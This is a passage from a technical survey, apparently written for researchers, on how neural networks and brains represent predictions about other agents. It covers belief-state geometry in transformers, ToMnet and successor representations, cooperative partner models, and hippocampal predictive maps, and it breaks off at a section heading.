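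An ideal predictor of this process moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. The distances closely matched those between the ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The network had kept information about later symbols even though training scored it only on the next one. That makes sense, because a distinction that doesn't help predict the next symbol can still affect the right prediction two steps later.

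The regression recovered these beliefs only from the activations of all the layers joined together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. The final layer's output is used only to predict the next symbol, so the network can drop any distinction there that doesn't affect that prediction. Attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, can still retrieve those distinctions from the earlier layers. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes overfitting easier, and the shuffling and held-out checks that Shai and colleagues describe were for Mess3, not this process.

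The forecasts for the two people at the workbench who each take 80% of the parts also differ only when they are longer, so a researcher who probed only the last layer of a robot's network could miss the difference.

A failed linear probe isn't conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly but does not represent its beliefs linearly. Trained networks do represent them linearly, but this is an empirical finding that the theory does not require.

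### Beliefs that predict the same future

Belief states and predictive states both summarise the information in the past that helps predict the future. A belief state, however, refers to hidden conditions, which an engineer can divide more finely than prediction requires. Suppose the engineer splits "busy" into "measuring" and "sanding", but people in either condition take parts equally often and become free equally quickly. A belief of 0.3 in measuring and 0.1 in sanding then predicts the same responses as 0.1 and 0.3, so a network only needs to represent the total, 0.4.

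*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) shows how to remove this redundancy by merging any two beliefs that match in the probability they give each future sequence. What remains depends only on the data, which is all the network has to learn from. For systems that also take actions, *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of merging gives an idealised PSR that covers every possible test. *AI in a vat* (2025) works out how beliefs update in such systems.

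Some processes, like Jaeger's counterexample in PSR theory, have predictive states but can't be generated by any model with finitely many hidden states. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on two of these. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate the first, called Bloch Walk. The second, the Moon process, can't be generated by any finite quantum model either, but it has a three-dimensional linear description. The networks themselves are classical, and their activations are ordinary numbers that don't have to be probabilities.

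A linear map recovered the ideal predictive states of both processes from transformers and from recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. The angles between pairs of recovered states closely matched the ideal, with an *R*² of at least 0.99. When Riechers and colleagues tried to read out the beliefs of a conventional model that remembers the last three symbols, *R*² was only between 0.36 and 0.56. Untrained networks also fitted badly. A larger conventional model might have done better, but the results are still good evidence that searching a network for hidden conditions can fail even when its predictions can be found.

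### How attention builds the state

An ideal predictor updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer handles this difference for Mess3. Attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one version of the process, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55, so a symbol three steps further back counts about a sixth as much. The trained network's attention weights followed this decay closely. The sums only approximate the ideal beliefs and form a different fractal, which the rest of the layer then transforms into the correct one.

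Piotrowski and colleagues also give the best answer to the worry that fitting makes the match look better than it is. They found both fractals with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most and doesn't use the ideal beliefs.

A robot's network would have to track much more than one process. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent processes into a single stream with 432 possible symbols. A joint belief about all five processes needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the separate beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If larger networks do the same, expectations about a person might occupy a few dimensions separate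 from those for tools and parts, which would make them easier to find and change.

Separate beliefs lose information when the things they describe are correlated. To test this, the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones, which ties the beliefs about the five processes together. The networks still learned separate beliefs first. With a lot of noise, they later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost information, but with a little noise they kept the separate beliefs. A robot's network could similarly represent a person's tiredness and the stage of the task but fail to represent that the person refuses parts only when tired and at the gluing stage.

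### Larger models, natural text and a card game

The original processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold only a compressed version of it.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used ordinary-looking text with a known hidden state. Jerpelea steered the activations of an existing language model, Gemma 2 2B, along one of eight directions while it wrote. The active direction was the hidden state. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average before the state moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. Jerpelea could calculate the ideal belief about the hidden state at every token from how likely Gemma was to produce that token under each of the eight directions.

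Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49 and identified the active state 58% of the time. An ideal observer would be right 76% of the time, and random guessing 12.5%. Another network, trained on text where the state jumped at random to any of the other seven, reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state, and only about 0.08 from learning how one state follows another. Neither Jerpelea nor Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether their networks use these beliefs.

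In both cases the researcher knew the answer in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a large language model, Gemma 2 9B, where the answer was unknown. Levinson grouped features of the model's activations and looked for groups that formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. If a point's position in the shape represents a belief, that position should predict the next token better than any single feature. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of 3 randomly assembled groups did.

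Steering gave weaker results. The best group, which seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, scored 0.42 on a scale up to 1, but one of the random groups reached 0.36. Levinson also notes that a group can pass the prediction test by combining several overlapping distinctions, without representing a belief. So far, belief states in large language models are a plausible guess for ordinary text, and the evidence is better for numbers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes language models that track the average and spread of a series of numbers. These estimates lie on curved surfaces in the activations, and steering has to follow the curve to control behaviour effectively. Adding a fixed direction may therefore work only for small changes.

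*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a setting with other agents. Kamel and colleagues trained a transformer on more than two million poker hands between simulated players with different styles. A nonlinear probe's estimates of a hand's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with values from simulations. The estimates were best in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing, so the probe may have computed much of the answer from the visible cards. They did not probe for what the opponents would do next.

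### A partner without a known process

A person at a workbench has no transition table, so researchers can't calculate the ideal belief and compare it with a robot's activations. Only the part of the method about observable events carries over. Researchers can use all the layers to fit probes for several tests, such as "take" and "take, take", and score them on what people do. They can also check whether the readings are consistent. For instance, the probabilities of "take, take" and "take, refuse" must add up to the probability of "take".

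Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate processes mixed together in the training data. The network then has to infer both which kind of person it is dealing with and what state that person is in. Simplex studied a simple version with 29 coins whose biases were evenly spaced. If the coin is fair and the first toss is heads, an ideal predictor that starts with all 29 coins equally likely raises its probability of heads from 0.5, the correct value, to about 0.66. The more coins in the training data, the longer the networks took to settle on the fair one. A robot trained with many kinds of people might likewise have poor expectations during its first few offers to a new person, and a probe should show those expectations getting worse before they improve.

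The robot's own habits also limit what a probe can find. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another holds it in place, and each action is followed by a noisy reading of the bit. Predicting the readings for every possible series of actions takes infinitely many states, because each further hold adds evidence about the bit. If the controller never holds more than twice in a row, six states are enough, including one for actions it never takes. Similarly, a robot that never interrupts someone who is gluing doesn't need to predict how they would react. A probe for that reaction might find nothing, even if the robot's other expectations are accurate. Baltieri and colleagues leave trained networks and models of other agents to future work.

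Jerpelea's method suggests another option: planting the hidden process in a simulated partner. An engineer could program a simulation of the person who is sometimes busy, train the robot with it, and fit a probe to the known beliefs. However, the probe would still output a probability of "busy" for a real person, even if nothing in that person's behaviour corresponded to the program's two conditions. Only the person's responses to later offers could reveal the error.

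## ToMnet: a network trained to predict where another agent will go

Researchers had to fit probes to the small transformers to find out what they had computed besides their symbol predictions. Another approach is to train a network on agents' behaviour and have it output its predictions directly. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) did this in *Machine Theory of Mind* with ToMnet, a network that takes an agent's movements around a grid as input and predicts what the agent will do. One of its outputs is a successor representation (SR), a forecast of where the agent will spend its time.

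### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed the SR in 1993. To see how it works, suppose the person at the workbench also walks to a shelf of parts. At each step, someone at the bench stays with probability 0.8 and goes to the shelf with probability 0.2. Someone at the shelf is equally likely to stay or return. These probabilities form a table, *T*. Multiplying *T* by itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead, which are 0.74 and 0.26 for someone who starts at the bench. Multiplying by *T* again gives 0.722 and 0.278 for three steps ahead.

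The SR adds up the probabilities for all future steps, but gives later steps less weight, multiplying by a discount *g* for each step of delay. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write it as

*M* = *T* + *gT*² + *g*²*T*³ + … = *T*(*I* − *gT*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With *g* = 0.5, the first entry is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.722 + …, which comes to 1.53.

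| Person is now at | *T*: bench next | *T*: shelf next | *M*: bench | *M*: shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| Shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

Each row of *M* adds up to 1/(1 − *g*), which is 2 here. Multiplying *M* by 1 − *g* makes each row add up to 1. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) calls this the normalised SR. For someone at the bench, it gives probabilities of 0.76 for the bench and 0.24 for the shelf. If the robot tosses a coin after every step and looks up the first time it lands heads, it will find the person at the shelf 24% of the time. An SR can therefore be scored by counting how often the person is found in each place, much as the predictions in a PSR can be scored by counting outcomes.

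The robot can also use *M* to plan. Suppose it has to sweep the floor by the shelf and loses 1 point, discounted, for every step the person spends there. The expected loss is 0.47 points if the robot starts while the person is at the bench and 0.82 if the person is at the shelf. For a different job, the robot needs only a new list of gains and losses for the two places, which it multiplies by the same *M*.

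*T* depends on the layout of the room and on someone's policy. When an agent learns an SR for itself, that policy is its own. If the policy is the human's, *M* represents where the human is expected to be, so it is an expectation about how a partner will behave over time.

That expectation holds only while the person's policy stays the same. If the robot starts to fetch parts, the person's probability of leaving the bench may fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The second row of *T* stays the same, but the second row of *M* changes from 1.18 and 0.82 to 1.29 and 0.71, because someone who returns from the shelf will now stay at the bench longer. One change in habit thus makes all of *M* out of date. Carvalho and colleagues count this among the SR's main limitations.

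### How it differs from a predictive state representation

An SR has one policy built in, so the robot cannot use it to predict how the person would respond to a change of plan, as it could with a PSR. That case would require computing a second SR.

The SR also assumes that the states are known. A camera can show whether someone is at the bench, but not whether they are busy. If the robot treats the person's last response, "take" or "refuse", as the state and learns an SR over those two states, it will make the same forecast after every "take". For the person who is sometimes busy, the PSR from the earlier example gives a 0.65 chance of another take after two takes in a row, but 0.55 after a refusal and then a take.

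Summing over time hides the order of events. A second person might leave the bench with probability 0.25 and return from the shelf with probability 0.875. This person goes to the shelf more often than the first but comes back sooner, and the bench row of *M* is the same for both, 1.53 and 0.47. A robot with only that row cannot work out how long a trip to the shelf will last.

The complete matrix does contain that information. Rearranging the definition gives

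*T* = (*I* + *gM*)⁻¹*M*,

and putting in the four entries of *M* from the table returns 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. With known states, *T* is enough to calculate the probability of any sequence of moves. An exact and complete *M* with a known *g* therefore loses nothing, although Carvalho and colleagues describe the SR as discarding information about individual transitions.

In practice, they are usually right, because a learned *M* is neither exact nor complete. With *g* = 0.99, the two rows become (71.6, 28.4) and (71.1, 28.9). Only the small difference between them shows how the person's next position depends on the current one, and an error of 1% would hide it.

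Larger environments have too many states to list, so researchers use features instead. A state's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature the agent will encounter from that state onward. If each state has its own feature, these totals are the SR. With fewer features than states, they generally do not determine *T*. For example, a feature for "within the robot's reach" might be 1 at the bench and 0 at both the shelf and the sink. The robot could use the feature's total to estimate how long the person will be within reach, but not where they will go when they leave.

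### ToMnet's three parts

ToMnet's agents occupy an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move as input, but not the agent's rewards, policy or identity. It predicts what happens next from a few of the agent's past episodes and sometimes the first part of a new one. Because it trains on many different agents, it learns to characterise a new agent from a small amount of behaviour.

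The network has three parts. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together, which gives a character embedding. The mental-state net combines this with the agent's moves so far in the current episode to produce a second embedding. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid, and outputs:

- the probability of each next move;
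- the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends;
- the SR over the squares of the grid, for discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

ToMnet's SR is normalised and includes the agent's current square. With a discount of 0.5, this version would be 0.88 and 0.12 for the person at the bench. Each prediction covers only the row for the current state, so one prediction isn't enough to recover *T*.

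The training targets for these outputs all came from the agents' behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues let each episode continue and compared the predictions with what the agent did, so nobody had to label an agent as greedy or short-sighted.

### Random and goal-seeking agents

The simplest agents chose their moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at a time from a "species". In one species, nearly every agent had a single move it almost always made. In another, agents varied their moves much more. ToMnet received zero to ten single moves by an agent and predicted the agent's next move.

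An ideal Bayesian observer who has seen an agent of the first species go left once should expect it to go left again with a probability of about 0.96. For the second species, the same observation raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.25. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal for whichever species it had trained on, and worse for agents from other species. Similarly, a robot trained only with very predictable partners would read too much into a person's first refusal. Training ToMnet on a mixture of the two species removed much of this problem, because the network learned to allow for both.

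The next agents had goals. Each grid held four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one. Agents lost 0.01 points per move and planned the best route. After watching one full episode, ToMnet predicted an agent's next move, target and successor representation (SR) in a new maze, and the predictions looked much like the agent's real behaviour. It also made sensible predictions about agents it had never seen, such as that an agent in a corner would move out of it.

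Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which made these agents go to the nearest object. ToMnet learned to treat a short path to an object as weak evidence that the agent preferred it. If ToMnet had seen an agent take a long detour to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would seek out orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a short path to the green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would go to whatever object was close.

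### Agents that had learned their own behaviour

The last and hardest group consisted of neural networks that had learned by trial and error how to move. They earned points by reaching a subgoal and then their preferred object. Some had memory but no sight, some could see the 5-by-5 block of squares around them but had no memory, and some had both. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others.

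They also measured how much each embedding contributed. The figures below are losses on the new agents, where lower is better.

| Embeddings available to the prediction net | Next move | Objects consumed | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, but shuffled between agents | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

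A loss of 0.73 for the next move means ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual move a probability of about 48%. Without the embeddings, it gave about 33%, and an even guess among five moves would give 20%. Character mattered most for predicting which objects an agent would consume, as expected if preferences last from one episode to the next.

The bottom row amounts to a patching experiment. When the prediction net received the wrong agents' embeddings, the probability it gave the true move fell to about 13%, which is worse than guessing. The embeddings therefore carry information about individual agents, and the predictions depend on it.

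Reading the embeddings themselves was harder. For the goal-seeking agents, an embedding of two numbers was enough, and it sorted agents by their favourite object even when ToMnet trained only on next moves. The learned agents needed about eight numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues at first saw no structure in them. After they added a penalty for storing unnecessary information, two of the eight numbers separated the three types of agent, two others separated their preferences, and the remaining four carried no information.

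The new embedding also split the agents without memory into those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise, a division the researchers had not known about. A list of traits drawn up in advance would have missed it.

### Predicting mistaken agents

In the Sally-Anne test, a standard false-belief task for children, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she will look in the basket.

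Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this for their grid. An agent with sight and memory sees its preferred blue object, then must walk away from it to reach the subgoal. When it arrives, the objects may swap places. The agent can see two squares in each direction, so it notices a swap near the subgoal but not one further away. Agents became much less likely to turn back for the blue object if they saw it disappear, but turned back as often as before if they didn't.

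ToMnet's input included every swap, even those the agent missed. ToMnet still predicted that agents would turn back after a distant swap and be less likely to do so after a near one. It was trained on 40 agents of this kind and tested on 40 others.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also checked the result on ordinary mazes by comparing each agent's behaviour with and without a swap. ToMnet predicted the overall pattern correctly, but its predictions made the limit of the agents' vision less sharp than it was. It predicted that distant swaps would affect the next move somewhat more than they did, as if the agents knew slightly more than they really did. An agent that misses a swap makes the same next move as before, but changes course when it eventually finds the object gone. ToMnet's SR predictions were useful here because they included these later corrections.

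The pattern hardly changed when ToMnet was trained on episodes without any swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that this ability comes from watching competent agents who see only part of their world, and not from anything special in ToMnet's design.

ToMnet's predictions don't establish whether it attributes beliefs to the agents. It may have learned something closer to "agents go back to where an object was when they last had it in view". In these mazes, that rule and an attributed belief lead to the same predictions, just as "busy" and "distrustful" did for the person at the workbench. Distinguishing them would require a new situation, such as one where a second agent can tell the first about the swap.

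### A direct readout of beliefs

In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output that stated their beliefs about where each object was, as probabilities over the 121 squares and the possibility that the object was gone. They then trained ToMnet to predict these beliefs from an agent's past and present moves. Agents with a narrower view held false beliefs more often, and ToMnet's predictions reflected this, though they again blurred the edge of the view.

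The agents' belief outputs came from the same internal state as their movements but had no influence on those movements. Training pushed the outputs towards the objects' true positions. ToMnet was in effect predicting the output of a probe on another network, and that output could misrepresent what was guiding the agent.

People don't have a belief output. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably won't scale, because training requires access to others' beliefs and nobody can list every belief that might matter.

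### An observer that does not act

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet to output predictions, so reading its expectations requires no probe. An engineer can display the predicted successor representation (SR) as a map of the grid and compare it with the agent's path. But ToMnet's only task is to make predictions, and it never moves in the grid, so it has no behaviour that its predictions could affect. The agents it observes never had to react to being watched or helped.

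The subjects were also far simpler than people. They were programs in small mazes, and ToMnet saw everything they did. Even so, it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, according to a criticism by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger relayed in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). An infant who learned that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

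Another weakness is that Rabinowitz and colleagues judged the predicted SR mostly by eye, and a loss of 2.04 is hard to interpret. *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence* (Swaby, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers a better measure. It adapts ToMnet to predict which machine in a computer network an attacker is aiming for and what route the attacker will take. To score a predicted SR, the paper finds the way of shifting its probability to match the true SR that takes the least total movement, counted as the amount of probability multiplied by the distance it moves. It then divides that total by the greatest distance between any two machines in the network. If that distance is ten links, a prediction that puts all its probability on a machine next to the right one scores 0.1, and a prediction that puts it all at the opposite end of the network scores 1.

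The same score would suit a robot in a workshop, where expecting someone at the next bench is a smaller mistake than expecting them in the next room. Swaby and colleagues report accurate predictions for attackers that the network had not seen in training. However, these attackers followed a fixed rule and always took the shortest path to their target, so knowing the target was enough to work out most of the route.

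A predicted path can also be used to detect surprising behaviour. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark that tests whether machines' judgements of which behaviour is surprising match people's, includes a version of ToMnet that first watches videos of an agent and then predicts its path in a new scene. The further the agent strays from that path, the higher the model's surprise rating. A robot could use the same comparison to detect that its predictions about a person had failed, even if it couldn't identify the cause.

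### Successor features for other agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to put ToMnet inside agents that work with others. Some later systems learn where other agents' behaviour leads and act on what they learn, though not always as one would expect from a partner model.

In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated car that observes other drivers' actions but not their preferences. From those actions, it learns a set of features shared by all drivers, along with successor features and preference weights for each driver. Multiplying each of a driver's successor features by the matching weight and adding the results gives the value of an action, and the model assigns higher probabilities to higher-valued actions. Suppose a driver's successor features are 3 for speed and 1 for risk if they change lanes, and 2 for speed and 0 for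 risk if they stay. If the driver weights speed at 1 and risk at −0.5, the two actions are worth 2.5 and 2, and the model predicts a lane change with probability 0.62.

On a roundabout, Filos and colleagues' method correctly predicted about 95% of other drivers' actions in data it had not trained on. Its accuracy was a little over 80% when the car had no driving experience of its own, about the same as a network that only imitated the drivers. Driving practice improved the shared features, which improved the predictions about other drivers.

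When the car chooses an action, however, it multiplies the successor features in these models by its own preferences to calculate how well it would do by driving as the other drivers do, and then picks the best action. It uses the information about other drivers as a source of skills it can copy, not to predict what those drivers will do. If an experimenter changed one of the models and the car behaved differently, this would not show that the car expected that driver to act differently. Each model also describes one particular driver, so a new driver needs a new model, while ToMnet can characterise a new agent after a few episodes.

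The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) is closer to being a partner. It learns how likely each future state is, both with and without knowledge of the human's current action, and compares the two. If reaching for a hinge doubles the chance that the cabinet door is soon in place, that action has a large influence on the future. Training rewards the assistant for creating situations where the human's actions have this kind of influence, so it never has to work out what the human wants.

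The paper tests the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. In three kitchens, the pair scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 points on average, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 when the assistant moved at random. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. No real people took part, and the method assumes that the assistant can observe everything the human does.

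This assistant's expectations are harder to read than ToMnet's. Training computes rewards from forecasts of where human actions lead, but it produces a policy that maps situations to actions and has no output describing the partner. Any expectations about the human that remain are in the policy's activations, and finding them would take a probe.

### Partner predictions inside cooperating agents

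More recent designs keep a readable prediction and also use it to interact with other agents. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) argues that better interaction is the reason to have a theory of mind, and its model observer acts in the same world as the agents it observes. *ToMCAT* (2025) gives team members character and mental-state nets modelled on ToMnet's, which they use to infer their teammates' intentions. Other researchers have turned to language models. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) lists ToMnet beside later systems, most of which rely on models such as GPT-4 to reason about other minds.

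A human partner also has expectations about the robot, which ToMnet's agents did not have about ToMnet. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a small network trained only on what one agent believes can also handle beliefs about beliefs. If this result holds, a robot might learn to represent that a person is waiting because they think the robot is about to move.

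*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent with a network that outputs the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game supplies the correct labels for training. An engineer could read "onion, 0.9" and check whether the partner picks one up. In a workshop, somebody would have to write the list and label people's intentions, and the network would have no output for any intention missing from the list. The agent's other layers may also encode expectations that don't appear in the network's output, since Overcooked agents can form partner models even without a module for this.

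## The hippocampus: evidence that brains store predictions of what comes next

ToMnet produces a successor representation (SR) because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to. Some neuroscientists think brains also store an SR. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure that people and animals need for memory and for planning new routes. Like interpretability researchers, these neuroscientists have to read predictions from unlabelled activity. Psychologists have also found a way to detect an SR from behaviour alone.

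### Place cells as predictions

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that these cells together signal where the rat is likely to go, rather than where it is, as the traditional view holds.

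In this theory, each cell represents one place and fires in proportion to how often the animal can expect to be there, with later visits discounted. The activity of all the cells at one moment is a row of the SR matrix, and the activity of one cell across all the animal's locations is a column.

Suppose the person who walks between the workbench and the shelf has a cell for the shelf. Stachenfeld and colleagues count the current position as a visit, so with a discount of 0.5, the cell fires at 1.41 units when the person is at the shelf and 0.24 units when they are at the bench. If their chance of leaving the bench falls from 0.2 to 0.05, as in the earlier example, the cell's firing at the bench drops to 0.06 units, although the shelf is no further away.

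The two views are hard to tell apart in an empty room. An animal that wanders at random reaches nearby places sooner than distant ones, so a predictive cell's firing fades with distance, just as a location cell's does. Distinguishing the views requires recordings from animals that could not move freely or had a reason to go one way.

Barriers are the simplest case. A rat on one side of a wall won't soon reach a nearby place on the other side, so a predictive cell should fire on only one side. When a new obstacle in a maze forced rats to take a detour, place fields near the obstacle changed much more than distant ones. The SR changes in the same way, because discounting limits the obstacle's effect to places from which the rat would soon have reached that spot.

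When rats repeatedly run along a track in the same direction, their place fields stretch backwards, towards where the rats are coming from. If a cell represents a place the rat is about to reach, it should start firing before the rat gets there, which would stretch its field backwards. A cell whose firing depends only on distance from the centre of its field would not show this stretch.

To study the effect of reward, Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated an experiment in which rats swam in one direction round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. In the recordings, the segment with the platform contained the centres of the most place fields, followed by the segment just before it. The SR produces the same pattern because the rats lingered at the platform and always approached it from the same side. However, the SR also produces larger fields near the platform, whereas the recorded fields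 were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their account of reward is incomplete.

In one brain-imaging experiment, which did not involve physical space, people watched a series of abstract pictures whose order followed a random walk through a network with several clusters. Pictures that tended to be followed by the same pictures produced similar activity in the hippocampus. In another brain-imaging experiment, people moved around a virtual city where they could teleport between some locations. Hippocampal activity became more similar for objects that were close in distance and for objects that were close in travel time, and each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other.

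### Grid-like patterns

The entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, contains grid cells. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular lattice across the floor. Stachenfeld and colleagues argue that these lattices are a compressed form of the SR.

The compression uses eigenvectors, patterns that a matrix stretches or shrinks without changing their shape. In the earlier example of the bench and the shelf, *M* has two eigenvectors. It multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (2, −5) by about 0.35. These two patterns and their multipliers are enough to reconstruct *M*. With more places, the patterns start to look like waves. For an animal that wanders at random round a circular track, they are waves with one peak, two peaks and so on. In a room, waves in two directions combine into repeating patches.

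A brain could save effort by keeping the broad waves and dropping the fine ones, which mostly carry noise while the animal is still learning. Unlike ordinary smoothing, this does not blur predictions across walls. Changing the discount changes only the patterns' multipliers, so one set of grid cells could support both short-range and long-range predictions.

Like these eigenvectors, the grids of real grid cells line up with the walls in square rooms, vary more in circular ones, and differ between the two halves of a trapezoid. In rectangular rooms, though, an eigenvector can have different spacing along the length and the width, while the spacing of a real grid is roughly equal in all directions. Constraints such as ruling out negative firing rates make the model's patterns more like real grids.

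If an artificial network stored an SR in this form, the prediction for the shelf would be a weighted sum of the waves, so a linear probe could recover it, as with a linear PSR.

### Changing the rewards or the route

Interpreting neural recordings requires a theory of what each cell represents. A behavioural test can avoid needing such a theory, because someone who relies on an SR should make a characteristic mistake.

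Suppose you learn that corridor 1 leads through room 3 to a prize of $10, and corridor 2 leads through room 4 to a prize of $1. You then start several times directly in rooms 3 and 4, without seeing the corridors. In one version, you discover that somebody has swapped the prizes. In the other, somebody has swapped the exits instead, so room 3 now leads to the $1 prize and room 4 to the $10 prize. Corridor 2 is now the better choice in both versions, but whether you realise this depends on what you stored.

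| Strategy | Stored for each corridor | After the prizes swap | After the exits swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | The total reward to expect | Still chooses corridor 1 | Still chooses corridor 1 |
| Successor representation | Where the corridor finally leads | Changes to corridor 2 | Still chooses corridor 1 |
| Model-based | Only the next room | Changes to corridor 2 | Changes to corridor 2 |

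An agent that uses the SR multiplies the stored destinations by the current rewards, so it adapts to a new reward at once. It can't adapt to a new route until it has made a full trip from corridor 1 to the end, because only then does it update the entry that links the corridor to its old destination. A model-based planner works out each trip one step at a time and adapts to both changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken adapting to either change as a sign of model-based learning.

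Psychologists ran this test on 58 people, with pictures of faces, scenes and objects in place of rooms. Each person played 20 games. The rewards swapped in 8 games, the transitions swapped in 8, and nothing changed in 4. People watched the sequences without choosing a route, and they rated which starting picture would lead to more reward both before and after the change.

Participants' preferences shifted more when the rewards had swapped than when the transitions had, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Pure model-based planning would not produce that difference. Pure use of the SR would not explain the results either, because participants clearly responded to the transition swap, compared with games where nothing changed. They also took longest to answer after a transition swap, which is consistent with sometimes correcting a stored prediction by thinking through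 the steps. A mixture of the two strategies fitted their ratings best.

A second experiment tested whether the result arose simply because people find new routes harder to learn than new rewards. In it, 88 people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. In an added condition, a large new reward made a different exit the best one from a middle room. People had to learn only about a reward, but they should now expect to end up in a different room, so a stored SR would be out of date. Compared with a simple change of rewards, the odds that someone changed their first choice were about 52% as high in this condition and about 45% as high after a change of route. The difficulty of learning routes therefore doesn't explain the result.

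This added condition is the most relevant to human partners because the castle's layout stayed the same and only the sensible policy changed. A robot faces a similar problem when a person who used to go from the shelf to the sink starts going to the door instead.

### How far people rely on stored predictions

Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a task that measures a person's strategy continually, so it can track changes that a test with one informative choice per game can't. In their game, 100 people chose one of two islands and then one of two boats there. Each boat had its own chance of holding treasure. Between these voyages, a randomly chosen boat visited the player's home island and revealed whether it held treasure, so players could learn about a boat without travelling to it.

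A model-based player values an island by its better boat, while an SR player averages the two boats' payoff probabilities, weighted by how often they have chosen each boat. Suppose the boats at island A pay off with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, those at island B with 0.675 and 0.325, and the player has picked the better boat 90% of the time at both islands. The SR values are then 0.78 for A and 0.64 for B, so both strategies favour A.

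Now the two boats at each island swap reward probabilities. Island A still has a boat that gives a reward 85% of the time, so a model-based player who has learned the new probabilities keeps choosing A. The SR player's weights still reflect the old habits, so the player values A at 0.22 and B at 0.36 and wrongly chooses B.

Kahn and Daw found that people mix the two strategies in proportions that vary from person to person, and that they rely less on the SR when their future states are harder to predict. An AI might likewise use stored predictions about a steady partner and recalculate for an erratic one. If so, a test with only one kind of partner would be misleading.

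The answer can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, people learned the layout of a museum whose rooms formed several wings. An SR model best explained how quickly they responded, while a model that explicitly represented the wings best explained their choices. If the same holds for a robot, its response times and its choices around a person could suggest different expectations.

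### Rats and people in the same maze

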